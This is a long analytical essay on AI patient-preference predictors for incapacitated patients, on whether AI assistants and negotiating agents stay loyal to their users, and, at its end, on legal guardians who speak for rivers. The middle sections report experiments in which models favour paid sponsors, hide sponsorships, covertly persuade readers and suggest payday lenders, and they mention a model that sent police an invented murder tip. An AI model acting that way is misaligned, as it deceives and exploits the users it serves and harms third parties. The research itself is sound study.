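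A predictor can be more accurate overall and still make worse mistakes. Out of 1,000 such people, 652 want CPR and 348 do not. Suppose a model correctly identifies 150 of those who would refuse, but wrongly marks 96 people who want CPR as refusing it. It is right about 706 people, 54 more than if it had guessed that everyone wants CPR. But doctors who followed it would withhold CPR from 96 people who wanted it. These numbers are invented, and a real model's balance of errors could be better or worse, so anyone who plans to use a predictor needs to know how often it makes each kind of error.

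The survey answers are an unreliable guide. Only 9.3 percent of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving CPR outside a hospital and going home, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A model trained on these answers will reproduce choices that may be based partly on mistaken estimates of survival.

Accuracy in predicting choices about CPR is also weak evidence of accuracy for other treatments. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* found that most older Swiss people wanted CPR but would forgo life-prolonging treatment if permanent mental incapacity was likely. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when nearly everyone makes the same choice. If 95 percent of people would refuse a treatment, a predictor that was right 90 percent of the time would do worse than one that always predicted refusal.

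### When agreement is not prediction

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for ACPAgent, a program built on the language model GPT-4o. The researchers tested it in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 and over. Participants chose the activities and goals that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness, and decided whether they would want CPR in each. They saw ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding. They agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent.

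In nine of those 65 cases, however, the participant had just chosen the opposite. ACPAgent matched people's own choices in only 56 cases.

| | Cases out of 75 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed after reading ACPAgent's reasons | 65 | 86.7 |
| ACPAgent matched the participant's own earlier choice | 56 | 74.7 |
| Always guessing the group's most common choice in each scenario | 53 | 70.7 |

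ACPAgent beat the simple guess by three decisions, which could easily be luck. In 9 of the 19 cases where it contradicted a participant, the participant switched to its answer. A program that could persuade everyone would reach 100 percent agreement even if it chose at random. Some participants may have switched for good reasons, perhaps because ACPAgent raised something they had overlooked. But an unconscious patient cannot read the reasons and reconsider, so the relevant figure for her is the 74.7 percent agreement before participants changed their minds.

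Other tests of language models have had mixed results. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted treatment choices with an average accuracy of 70.5 percent. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53 percent, close to a coin toss, when the model had five sample questions to learn from. It rose to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently an earlier report of this work, describes 50 synthetic patients based on the choices of real people in a study of cancer care. Synthetic patients may well be more consistent than real ones.

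*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) shows that a language model can also fail to use good personal evidence. Researchers gave several models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney, but the models predicted that person's other decisions little or no better than they had without the examples. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82 percent accuracy, or 76 percent in a version that allowed for indecision. The language models received the examples only in a prompt, so fine-tuning might have worked better.

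*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, by Nolan and colleagues, tested language models on 50 simulated cases. According to *The Enduring Promise*, the models gave medically reasonable recommendations based on invented clinical notes and profiles of each patient's values. Following a written profile is easier than working out what a real person values, and an invented patient has no wishes beyond the profile.

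Supporters of the personalised design put more weight on a study in which language models used long interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to survey questions. *The Enduring Promise* suggests that similar accuracy on medical questions, about 85 percent, would be much better than that of most relatives. But the 85 percent is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the models matched only about 68 percent. That would still be impressive for a stranger, but it is about as accurate as relatives are on medical questions.

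### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor (P4) has no good use, whatever evidence of their wishes the patient left. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, Alice messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking.

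If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model would still produce an answer, based on patterns in the general text it was first trained on. That answer would be a guess about people like Alice, which her family could mistake for evidence about her. The personalised predictor would then have the same fault that critics found in Rid and Wendler's predictor, but the fault would be harder to notice.

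Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. In this case, Alice belonged for years to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this view. She recently confided doubts to a friend, but still told her family what they expected to hear. Training tends to favour whatever the data repeat most, so the AI would probably predict her old view. Earp and colleagues could give the important material more weight, but anyone who already knows which messages are important can simply read them.

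Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool, which she calls a Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant statements in Alice's records and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The results would be much easier to check than a prediction, but the tool would be more intrusive, since a search for Alice's views on life support might show her husband evidence of an affair. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person, bound by confidentiality, could read the results first.

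Sorting the statements takes judgment too. In Marchegiani's example, the tool lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life-sustaining treatment, although many donors would want doctors to try everything first. Her family would also have to weigh the conflicting quotations, and relatives who project their own wishes onto patients could easily find a quotation to support those wishes.

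The dilemma is a good objection to a model trained on years of emails, but it overlooks evidence that falls between a clear statement and nothing. Past choices can help to predict a new one even if none of them answers the new question. In the kidney study, 20 decisions were enough for a simple model to predict others. If Alice had answered 20 questions about trading length of life against disability, a search tool could only return those answers, and her family would have to work out what they implied about the new question. A statistical model would probably do that better. Earp and colleagues include such questionnaires among their possible sources of data, so the best personalised predictor may be a questionnaire and a simple model, with little need for emails.

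### Convincing answers without evidence

A language model can write a persuasive answer with or without evidence to support it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested leading models on problems where someone's stated preferences did not determine an answer. The models systematically failed to distinguish these from problems where the preferences did determine one. An AI agent built on such a model might do something its user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted.

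*The Enduring Promise* suggests that relatives could check a model's reasons. For instance, the model might support a prediction about a man named John by citing an email of 6 June 1990 in which he told a friend he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. That would be a relevant reason if John wrote the email. But according to Marchegiani, there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular document. The model could also invent a dated email, and John's family would have to search his account to find out whether it was real.

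Fine-tuning could make an invented answer harder to doubt, because the model picks up the patient's way of writing. Marchegiani imagines a family reading "please just let me go" in their relative's familiar style. Developers could avoid this by having the software answer in neutral language. They could also have it show any supporting quotations with links to the originals, and report when there are none.

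### Who bears the mistakes

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) examines what fairness would require of a model that recommends do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, which instruct staff not to attempt CPR. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a DNR order. Ahmad attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on past orders would learn the effects of both. Forcing it to recommend DNR orders equally often for every group would not fix this, because it would override any real differences in what patients want.

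Developers could instead require the model to be wrong equally often for every group. Overall accuracy does not show whether a model meets this requirement. If a model is right about 75 percent of patients in a group that makes up 90 percent of the population, and 50 percent of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 72.5 percent. A model can therefore seem as accurate as patients' relatives while its predictions for a small group are no better than a coin toss.

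Ahmad points out that equal error rates are not enough either, because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient wants CPR, her family or doctors can still reconsider her care afterwards, but if it wrongly predicts that she would refuse, she may die. Ahmad suggests training models to treat the second mistake as worse.

Suppose a hospital decides that wrongly withholding CPR is four times as bad as giving it to someone who did not want it. Doctors should then withhold CPR only if the predicted probability of refusal is above 80 percent, because at 80 percent a 20 percent chance of the worse mistake, counted four times, equals an 80 percent chance of the other. A model built to be right as often as possible would predict refusal at anything above 50 percent. The number four is a value judgment, and patients will disagree about it.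 Someone who dreads surviving with brain damage might want a much lower threshold, so it would be better for patients to set their own while they can.

Hospitals and insurers have a financial reason to prefer one mistake to the other. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 publications and found lower healthcare costs among the arguments in favour of predictors. Some of the relatives whom Howard and colleagues interviewed feared that predictions would be used to limit expensive treatment. An insurer that could choose between several similarly accurate predictors would save money by choosing the one that predicted refusal most often. The patient would then be in much the same position as the future claimants in the Imerys bankruptcy, with an advocate picked by someone who pays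 less if the advocate is weak.

A predictor could also unintentionally disadvantage poor patients. Earp and colleagues mention insurance status among the facts a population model might use. Uninsured people may tell a survey that they would refuse a long stay in intensive care because they could not pay for it. The model would then predict refusal for an uninsured patient even if a charity was covering her bill. Leaving out cost would also be wrong, since some people do not want to spend their family's savings on a few more months of life. Survey researchers could ask each question twice, once with treatment free and once at its likely price.

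Supporters reply that people would remain responsible for the decision and that nobody would have to use a predictor. That reply would be more convincing if a rule said that hospitals and insurers may never cite a prediction as grounds for refusing treatment. The public seems fairly open to using predictors. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9 percent would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2 percent would not. However, respondents were judging a proposal, and nobody could yet show them how often a real predictor was wrong.

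### Patients with no one to speak for them

Patients with no family or close friends have the most to gain from a predictor. It offers a second opinion when a patient's wife knows him well, but it might be the only evidence of what an isolated patient would want, so even a model no better than a typical relative could improve that patient's care. Isolated patients may become more common as families shrink. Six of the 15 people who tried ACPAgent could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

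The same man would be the least protected if the prediction were wrong. Under Rid and Wendler's weak default, doctors follow the prediction unless a surrogate objects. If there is no surrogate, nobody objects, so the weak default works like a strong one. Funer and Hempeler describe a further proposal to give an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. The hospital would then probably choose the patient's proxy advocate, and would be the only one able to check or replace it.

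Checking the prediction would be hard even for a conscientious hospital, because there is no true answer to compare it with. The doctors cannot ask the man what he wants. If they withhold treatment and he dies, they will never find out, and if he recovers after treatment, the illness may have changed his mind. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* adds that survivors' answers suffer from hindsight bias, and that only a minority regret their treatment. A hospital that judged its predictor by interviewing survivors would therefore hear mostly from people who were glad to have been treated.

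These problems affect every incapacitated patient, but a wife can at least contradict a prediction by reporting what her husband said last month. Tests that use imaginary situations, such as the tests of relatives, show only how well a predictor works for the people in the study, who may be quite unlike an isolated patient. A comparison with partners excludes people without partners. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* acknowledges that the Swiss survey may also have had too few people in very poor health or in nursing homes. Isolated people may also want different things. One of the messages in Marchegiani's example is about not wanting to leave children alone, a reason to go on living that a childless man does not have.

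Researchers could close part of this gap by recruiting competent people who have nobody to name as a surrogate, recording their choices, and checking how often a predictor predicts them correctly. This would show how far to trust the predictor for people in the unconscious man's position, though not what he himself wants. Until someone does this, accuracy figures from people with families are weak evidence about him.

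Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictors to support best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. When nobody knows anything about the patient, this seems a better use of a population model. His doctors could record that most people in his condition would accept the treatment, and treat that as evidence of what is good for him, without claiming to know what he would have chosen. This approach would also suit patients who never formed a view. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* mentions young people hurt in accidents, who may never have expressed a preference about life support.

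### Why hospitals do not use them yet

Preference predictors do not appear to be in routine use in any hospital as of late 2026. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, October 2025) reported that none had reached clinical settings in the 18 years since the first proposal. In April 2026, the team behind the personalised design had not yet finished its prototype.

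Ferrario and colleagues blame how researchers have conceived the tool, arguing that most designs copy an advance directive by producing a few general preferences for use in every situation. A doctor treating a severe brain injury has to make urgent decisions while the outlook is still changing, and needs to know more than whether the patient would want CPR. Their explanation is plausible, but the accuracy results are reason enough for caution. A hospital would take on new costs and privacy risks for a tool that, on the best evidence so far, does only slightly better than assuming that everyone wants to be resuscitated.

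Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help people write advance directives. A directive is better evidence than a prediction and, unlike a prediction, it is a decision the patient has made. *The Enduring Promise* replies that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one, and that a recent review found no evidence that planning ahead made patients' care more likely to match their goals. If that is right, software that only makes the forms easier to fill in may not help much.

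*The Enduring Promise* discusses a suggestion for combining the two approaches. A predictor would draft an advance directive while the person is still competent, and the person would then correct it. This avoids the problem of having no answer to check the prediction against, because the person can still say what they would choose. The main danger is that people will accept whatever the draft contains, as some of ACPAgent's users did when they dropped a choice they had made minutes earlier. The software should therefore ask for the person's own answer before showing its prediction, and keep a record of both.

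## AI assistants and bargaining agents: loyalty to users who cannot check them

An unconscious patient cannot tell anyone that a prediction about her is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for a good book can say what she likes, question the answer or go elsewhere, but she may not know whose interests shaped the answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote a randomly chosen fifth of the books in a catalogue to American readers. About 61 percent of the readers chose a promoted book, and fewer than a quarter noticed any bias.

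### Who pays for the assistant

A user usually picks her own assistant and can stop using it. The company that provides it decides almost everything else, including how the assistant is trained, what instructions it receives before each conversation and what counts as success. The company may earn money from subscriptions, commissions or advertisers, and any of these can put its interests in conflict with hers. Even a company funded by subscriptions gains if she depends on the assistant more than is good for her.

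Advertising adds a paying party who wants a particular answer. Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at an annual rate of about $100 million (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

The conflict remains even as models improve. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of a company that sells both subscriptions and ads, points out that an assistant can use its understanding of a shopper's needs both to find her a better product and to match her to a more valuable ad. She then has more to lose when the ad interferes with the advice.

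Ads in search results are separate from the other results, and a user can scroll past or block them. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the model that answers the question also picks the products and describes them, and the user never sees the answer she would have got without the sponsor. She can check the price of a flight on another site, but there may be no check as simple for advice on whether to see a doctor or accept a settlement.

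### The case for treating developers as fiduciaries

Lange argues that the developer of such an assistant is often a fiduciary, partly because the developer can keep changing how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. These choices affect users' mental health, time and decisions. Users cannot inspect the system, and over months they come to rely on the developer's judgment as they confide in the assistant and build routines around it.

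To be a fiduciary, the developer must have undertaken to act for the user; control and reliance alone are not enough. No contract contains this undertaking, and the terms of service may disclaim it, but Lange finds it in the product's design. A company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, and fiduciary law typically holds people to such an undertaking even if their contracts disclaim it.

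If the premises hold, the developer owes users four duties, including loyalty, care and candour. Loyalty means that the developer must not put its own interests, or an advertiser's, ahead of users' interests. Care requires it to make competent decisions and look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as growing delusions. Candour requires it to tell users about important facts and changes.

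The duty of good faith limits the developer's reasons for changing the assistant. Suppose a company decides that people would be better off if its assistant argued with them more. It announces and explains the change, and expects to lose money from it. Lange thinks this would still wrong users who had set up their assistants to behave differently, because they never authorised the company to decide what was good for them. Children's lawyers who object to the best-interests standard make a similar complaint.

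The premise about an undertaking is the weakest. A shop assistant can be warm and attentive without anyone supposing that she puts the customer ahead of the shop. Lange replies that the strength of the undertaking depends on what the product is for, how much its design encourages users to disclose, and how long they are meant to keep using it. A companion app and a general assistant that someone has used for months clearly qualify. This test seems reasonable, but it probably leaves out a chatbot that sells someone a single flight, which is an obvious place for sponsored advice.

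A developer that cannot remove a conflict of interest must neutralise it by keeping it from affecting the developer's decisions. If that fails, the developer must stop the conflicted activity. To neutralise the conflict, Lange would have companies separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, record the reasons for design decisions and let outsiders review the training.

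This may be harder for AI companies than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a reviewer can compare the two. If a company trains an assistant to keep people coming back, the conflict of interest is part of how the assistant learned to answer. Lange does not object to training on signals that track whether users benefited. Satisfaction ratings are a flawed substitute for those signals, and they become a loyalty problem when a company knows about a flaw and doesn't fix it because that would reduce engagement.

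*Who Does Your AI Work For?* turns similar duties into features users would see. An assistant funded by payday lenders would have to say so when someone asked about small-business loans, perhaps at the top of the message. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, could remind users who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. Disclosure would be required whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. The assistant would also ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation, admit uncertainty, and challenge users who seem mistaken, even if that made them less likely to return. It would still answer questions about vaping, with a warning, because an adviser is not a moral authority.

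Most of these features would be easy to build. But people who see the same privacy question every day will probably stop reading it, and a disclosure at the top of a message helps only if the reader knows how much to discount what follows.

Some future users may be influenced without seeing an answer they could discount. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) consider AI that interprets brain signals, for example to let a paralysed person move a robotic arm. The same access could allow a company to nudge the person's choices before he is aware of making them. Bhattacharjee et al. propose a "guardian model" that builds loyalty, care and confidentiality into the technology, backed by legislation and outside oversight. Current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts, and consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress. But some sleep headbands already monitor brain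 activity and respond with sound.

### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

Lange's argument is a narrower version of a proposal that the law professor Jack Balkin made in 2016. Balkin wanted the law to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries" because they know so much about their users. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and a company cannot put both groups first when their interests conflict. If a company makes its money from advertising, its shareholders gain when it collects more data and holds people's attention for longer, even when users would be better off if it did less of both.

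Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A factory owner must obey pollution limits even if the shareholders would earn more by dumping waste in a river, and a legal duty to users would limit directors in the same way.

This is a good answer to the claim that the two duties contradict each other, but it does not remove the incentive. A user cannot measure how far an answer leans towards a sponsor in the way an inspector can measure what is in the river, so a company could profit from small breaches that nobody is likely to notice. Khan and Pozen also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across a huge platform, and for AI assistants enforcement seems the more serious problem.

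Human professionals also have owners, fees and temptations, but a client normally pays her own lawyer. An advertiser pays for advice that somebody else receives, much as Imerys paid the representative of the people it might have harmed. So the objection is stronger against an assistant funded by ads than against one funded by its users.

Khan and Pozen also worried that calling companies fiduciaries would take the place of stronger measures. Lange proposes the duties as an addition to regulation and competition policy, but acknowledges that companies might adopt a few of the recommended procedures and claim to have complied.

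### What models do when a sponsor pays

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which the user does not see, identified certain airlines as sponsors and encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. A traveller then asked for help choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. The researchers counted how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

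Eighteen of the 23 models did so more than half the time. Other experiments tested whether models would disclose the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored flight, and whether they would suggest a payday lender to someone in financial trouble. Payday lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost. The table gives the rates for four leading models of the time.

| | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after raising a sponsored flight | Suggested a payday lender |
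|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Grok recommended the more expensive flight most often but was the most open about sponsorship. Claude almost never suggested the lender, but it nearly always failed to mention the sponsorship. A single loyalty score would hide these differences, and a company that tested only for harmful loans would conclude that Claude needed no further work.

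The models misled travellers mostly through what they emphasised and omitted, which is harder to catch than a false statement. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

Models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight to apparently well-off travellers 64 percent of the time and to poorer ones 49 percent of the time. A loyal adviser would not recommend a more expensive flight merely because the traveller could afford it. Even when travellers could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the sponsored one 21 percent of the time.

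Raising the sponsor's commission had no consistent effect, so the models behaved more like employees following a manager's hint than like bribed advisers. In *Loyalty Capture*, models also tended to favour a supervisor's interests, even without a hint to do so.

Instructions to serve only the customer reduced sponsored recommendations in many models. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when told whose interests to serve, whether the customer's, the company's or both equally. They often recommended it more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers do not establish why. A booking site that told one of these models to serve only the customer, without testing the effect, could have made its advice worse.

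Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average. Sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others cost $500 to $700, so a traveller who always took the advice would overpay by about $350 a trip on average (47 percent of the $750 gap between the midpoints).

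Maier and colleagues also found a remedy that users can apply. When the traveller asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the rate fell from 47 percent to 1 percent in the ten models and from 53 percent to zero in the OpenAI ones. The average loss would then be less than $10. This is worth trying when buying something with a clear price. It is less promising when the assistant chooses from thousands of products, because the assistant could leave the best ones out of the table. The remedy also requires the user to suspect a problem.

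The payday-loan results are less certain than they look. By the researchers' count, both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 100 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. But the researchers counted promotions by searching for certain words, including "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would also have counted. They read 30 replies and put the error below 2 percent. That sample is too small to support the estimate, since even if none of the 30 was a warning, the true share could be as high as 10 percent. Most of the replies probably were promotions, but the method cannot show that all of them were.

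Small measurement choices affected other results too. In an early run, the model grading the answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, when the original study implied about 65 percent. A regulator relying on a company's own summary of such a test could not have spotted this problem without the code and the replies.

All these experiments used a written prompt to tell the model what the sponsor wanted. A company could instead train the model to favor sponsors, and an auditor who read only the prompt would find nothing wrong.

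### Why labels helped so little

Wu and colleagues measured what models recommend, but not whether people follow the advice. Salvi and colleagues tested that with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, with varying instructions.

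| | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

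The score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were, with zero for readers who noticed no bias.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. When it was, the warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This weakens the case for proposals that rely on disclosure, including much of what *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes.

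The labels may have failed because they identified the sponsored books but did not show that the chatbots undersold the alternatives. The chatbots wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often described the alternatives flatly or with caveats. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot talked down the others.

Disclosure may also hurt the company. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising notice. This would give companies a reason to avoid disclosure, which does little for users. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests that open assistants might earn more trust in the long run. That is possible, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test it.

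The readers may not have lost much. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others, roughly a third of the time. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or about one in seven of those who had kept it.

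The experiment is strong evidence that chatbots can steer people without their noticing, but only weak evidence that the steering hurts them. Paying twice the price for a flight would hurt a traveller, but nobody has yet run the same experiment with real travellers spending their own money. On Lange's account, the company would be disloyal whether or not the steering hurt anyone.

Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part of a system that recommends products from the part that earns money on them, and having independent auditors examine the hidden instructions. An auditor could also ask a model the same question a thousand times with a sponsor and a thousand times without. No individual user can run this test, which would reveal a bias that isn't visible in any single answer.

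### Agents that buy and sell for people

An agent that completes the purchase gives its user even less to check, because she may see only the receipt. Even if its developer is loyal to her, the agent can serve her badly if the seller knows how to influence it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models as agents on websites containing nudges, which are design features that steer people towards a choice. The models were highly susceptible to them. More reasoning did not solve the problem but changed which kinds of nudge worked best.

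Personal details can also make an agent spend too much. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that a model's willingness to pay could become extreme when it was given hints that the user liked expensive options. Hotels could exploit this by writing more flattering descriptions. The paper recommends larger models for travel advice and simple safeguards such as shuffling the order of the options and checking that the agent prefers the lower price when all else is equal.

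Sellers will have agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, with invented customers and businesses, that Microsoft built to study what happens when AI represents both sides. A customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a list, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays.

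The best models came close to the best possible results for customers, but only when the search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also had a severe bias towards the first offer it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant could win customers by answering quickly instead of cooking well. The customer would get a meal that roughly matched her request and would not learn about the better offer that arrived a moment later. A human lawyer who always took the first settlement offer would have the same fault, but her client could at least ask about other offers.

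#### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings for real people. In December 2025, 69 employees each told the AI model Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted it to negotiate. Their agents, each with a budget of $100, then traded for a week on the company's messaging system and could not consult them. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned.

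Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. Nobody knew which model they had.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, completed about two fewer deals each and got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus agent charged $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the $20 average price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

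Instructions made much less difference than the model did. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. After Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, aggressive instructions did not get sellers or buyers significantly better prices. A client who tells a weak lawyer to be tougher may be no better off either, but she can see that the lawyer is doing badly.

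The people with weaker agents mostly did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

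With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. Some participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. But they saw the results of all four versions side by side, which customers normally don't. Someone with one agent and one set of deals would be much less likely to notice that another agent would have done better.

Anthropic sells both models, so the finding that the more expensive one gets better deals is convenient for the company, but the random assignment makes the gap in deal prices believable. The market was friendly, made up of colleagues who had volunteered. The gap could be larger in ordinary commerce, where a business that profits from every sale has more reason to exploit a weak agent. The other party's interests matter too, since every dollar a stronger agent wins comes from them.

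### What the law requires so far

American law does not generally require an AI assistant to be loyal to its user. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to chatbots, so a chatbot could favour an advertiser over the user without telling her.

There is more law on disclosure, but most of the new rules require companies to tell consumers that they are not talking to a human. A growing number of states have such rules, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). The readers in the book experiment who used a chatbot already knew they were not talking to a human, and knowing this did not help them work out which books the chatbot was promoting.

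California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reports that the law requires notices that the software is not human, a published plan for preventing suicidal content, and extra protection for minors. A user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. But PPC Land's *California law requires AI to tell you it's AI* explains that the law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service. An assistant that only handles bookings for a travel site may therefore well be exempt.

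Washington's new law comes closer to a duty of loyalty, though mainly for children. From January 2027 it will ban manipulative tactics that keep minors talking or encourage them to hide things from their parents, according to a web summary, *Washington Gov. Ferguson Signs HB 2225 Requiring AI Companion Chatbot Disclosures*. More rules may follow, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes those passed recently as focused on transparency and safety.

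The older law on deceptive advertising may do more about sponsors. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a ranking can be deceptive if it looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. Wu and colleagues think hiding a sponsorship in a chat could break the same rule. If so, many models in their experiments would have exposed a real booking site to legal action. But a clear label would satisfy the rule, and the labels in the book experiment barely changed what people chose.

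Companies can also set stricter rules for themselves, such as a ban on letting sponsors influence answers. Users would have to trust the company to follow the rule and not to drop it later. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are now experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, though they once called ads in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

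## Third parties with no say: rivers, animals and people affected by AI agents

A traveller whose assistant favours a sponsor can still tell it where she wants to go. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has no wishes, but since 2017 it has been a legal person with two people appointed to speak for it. People affected by somebody else's AI agent do have wishes, but usually nobody represents them. In July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it 81 days later, when the model's developer told them.

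### Two people who speak for a river

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled the historical claims of the Whanganui iwi, or tribes, over the river. It made the river and its tributaries, from the mountains to the sea, a single legal person called Te Awa Tupua.

Two people jointly hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which acts in the river's name. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the environment minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown (the national government). Each side must tell the other whom it has in mind and invite comments, and the two sides then jointly appoint both people for three years. Removing a guardian early requires both sides to agree, so a minister who finds a guardian troublesome has to persuade the iwi or wait for the term to end. The asbestos representative whom Duro Dyne could dismiss for not negotiating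 "productively" had much less security.

The guardians act as landowner for the parts of the riverbed that the Crown used to own, and can take part in official proceedings that affect the river. They also administer a NZ$30 million fund for the river, according to Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017).

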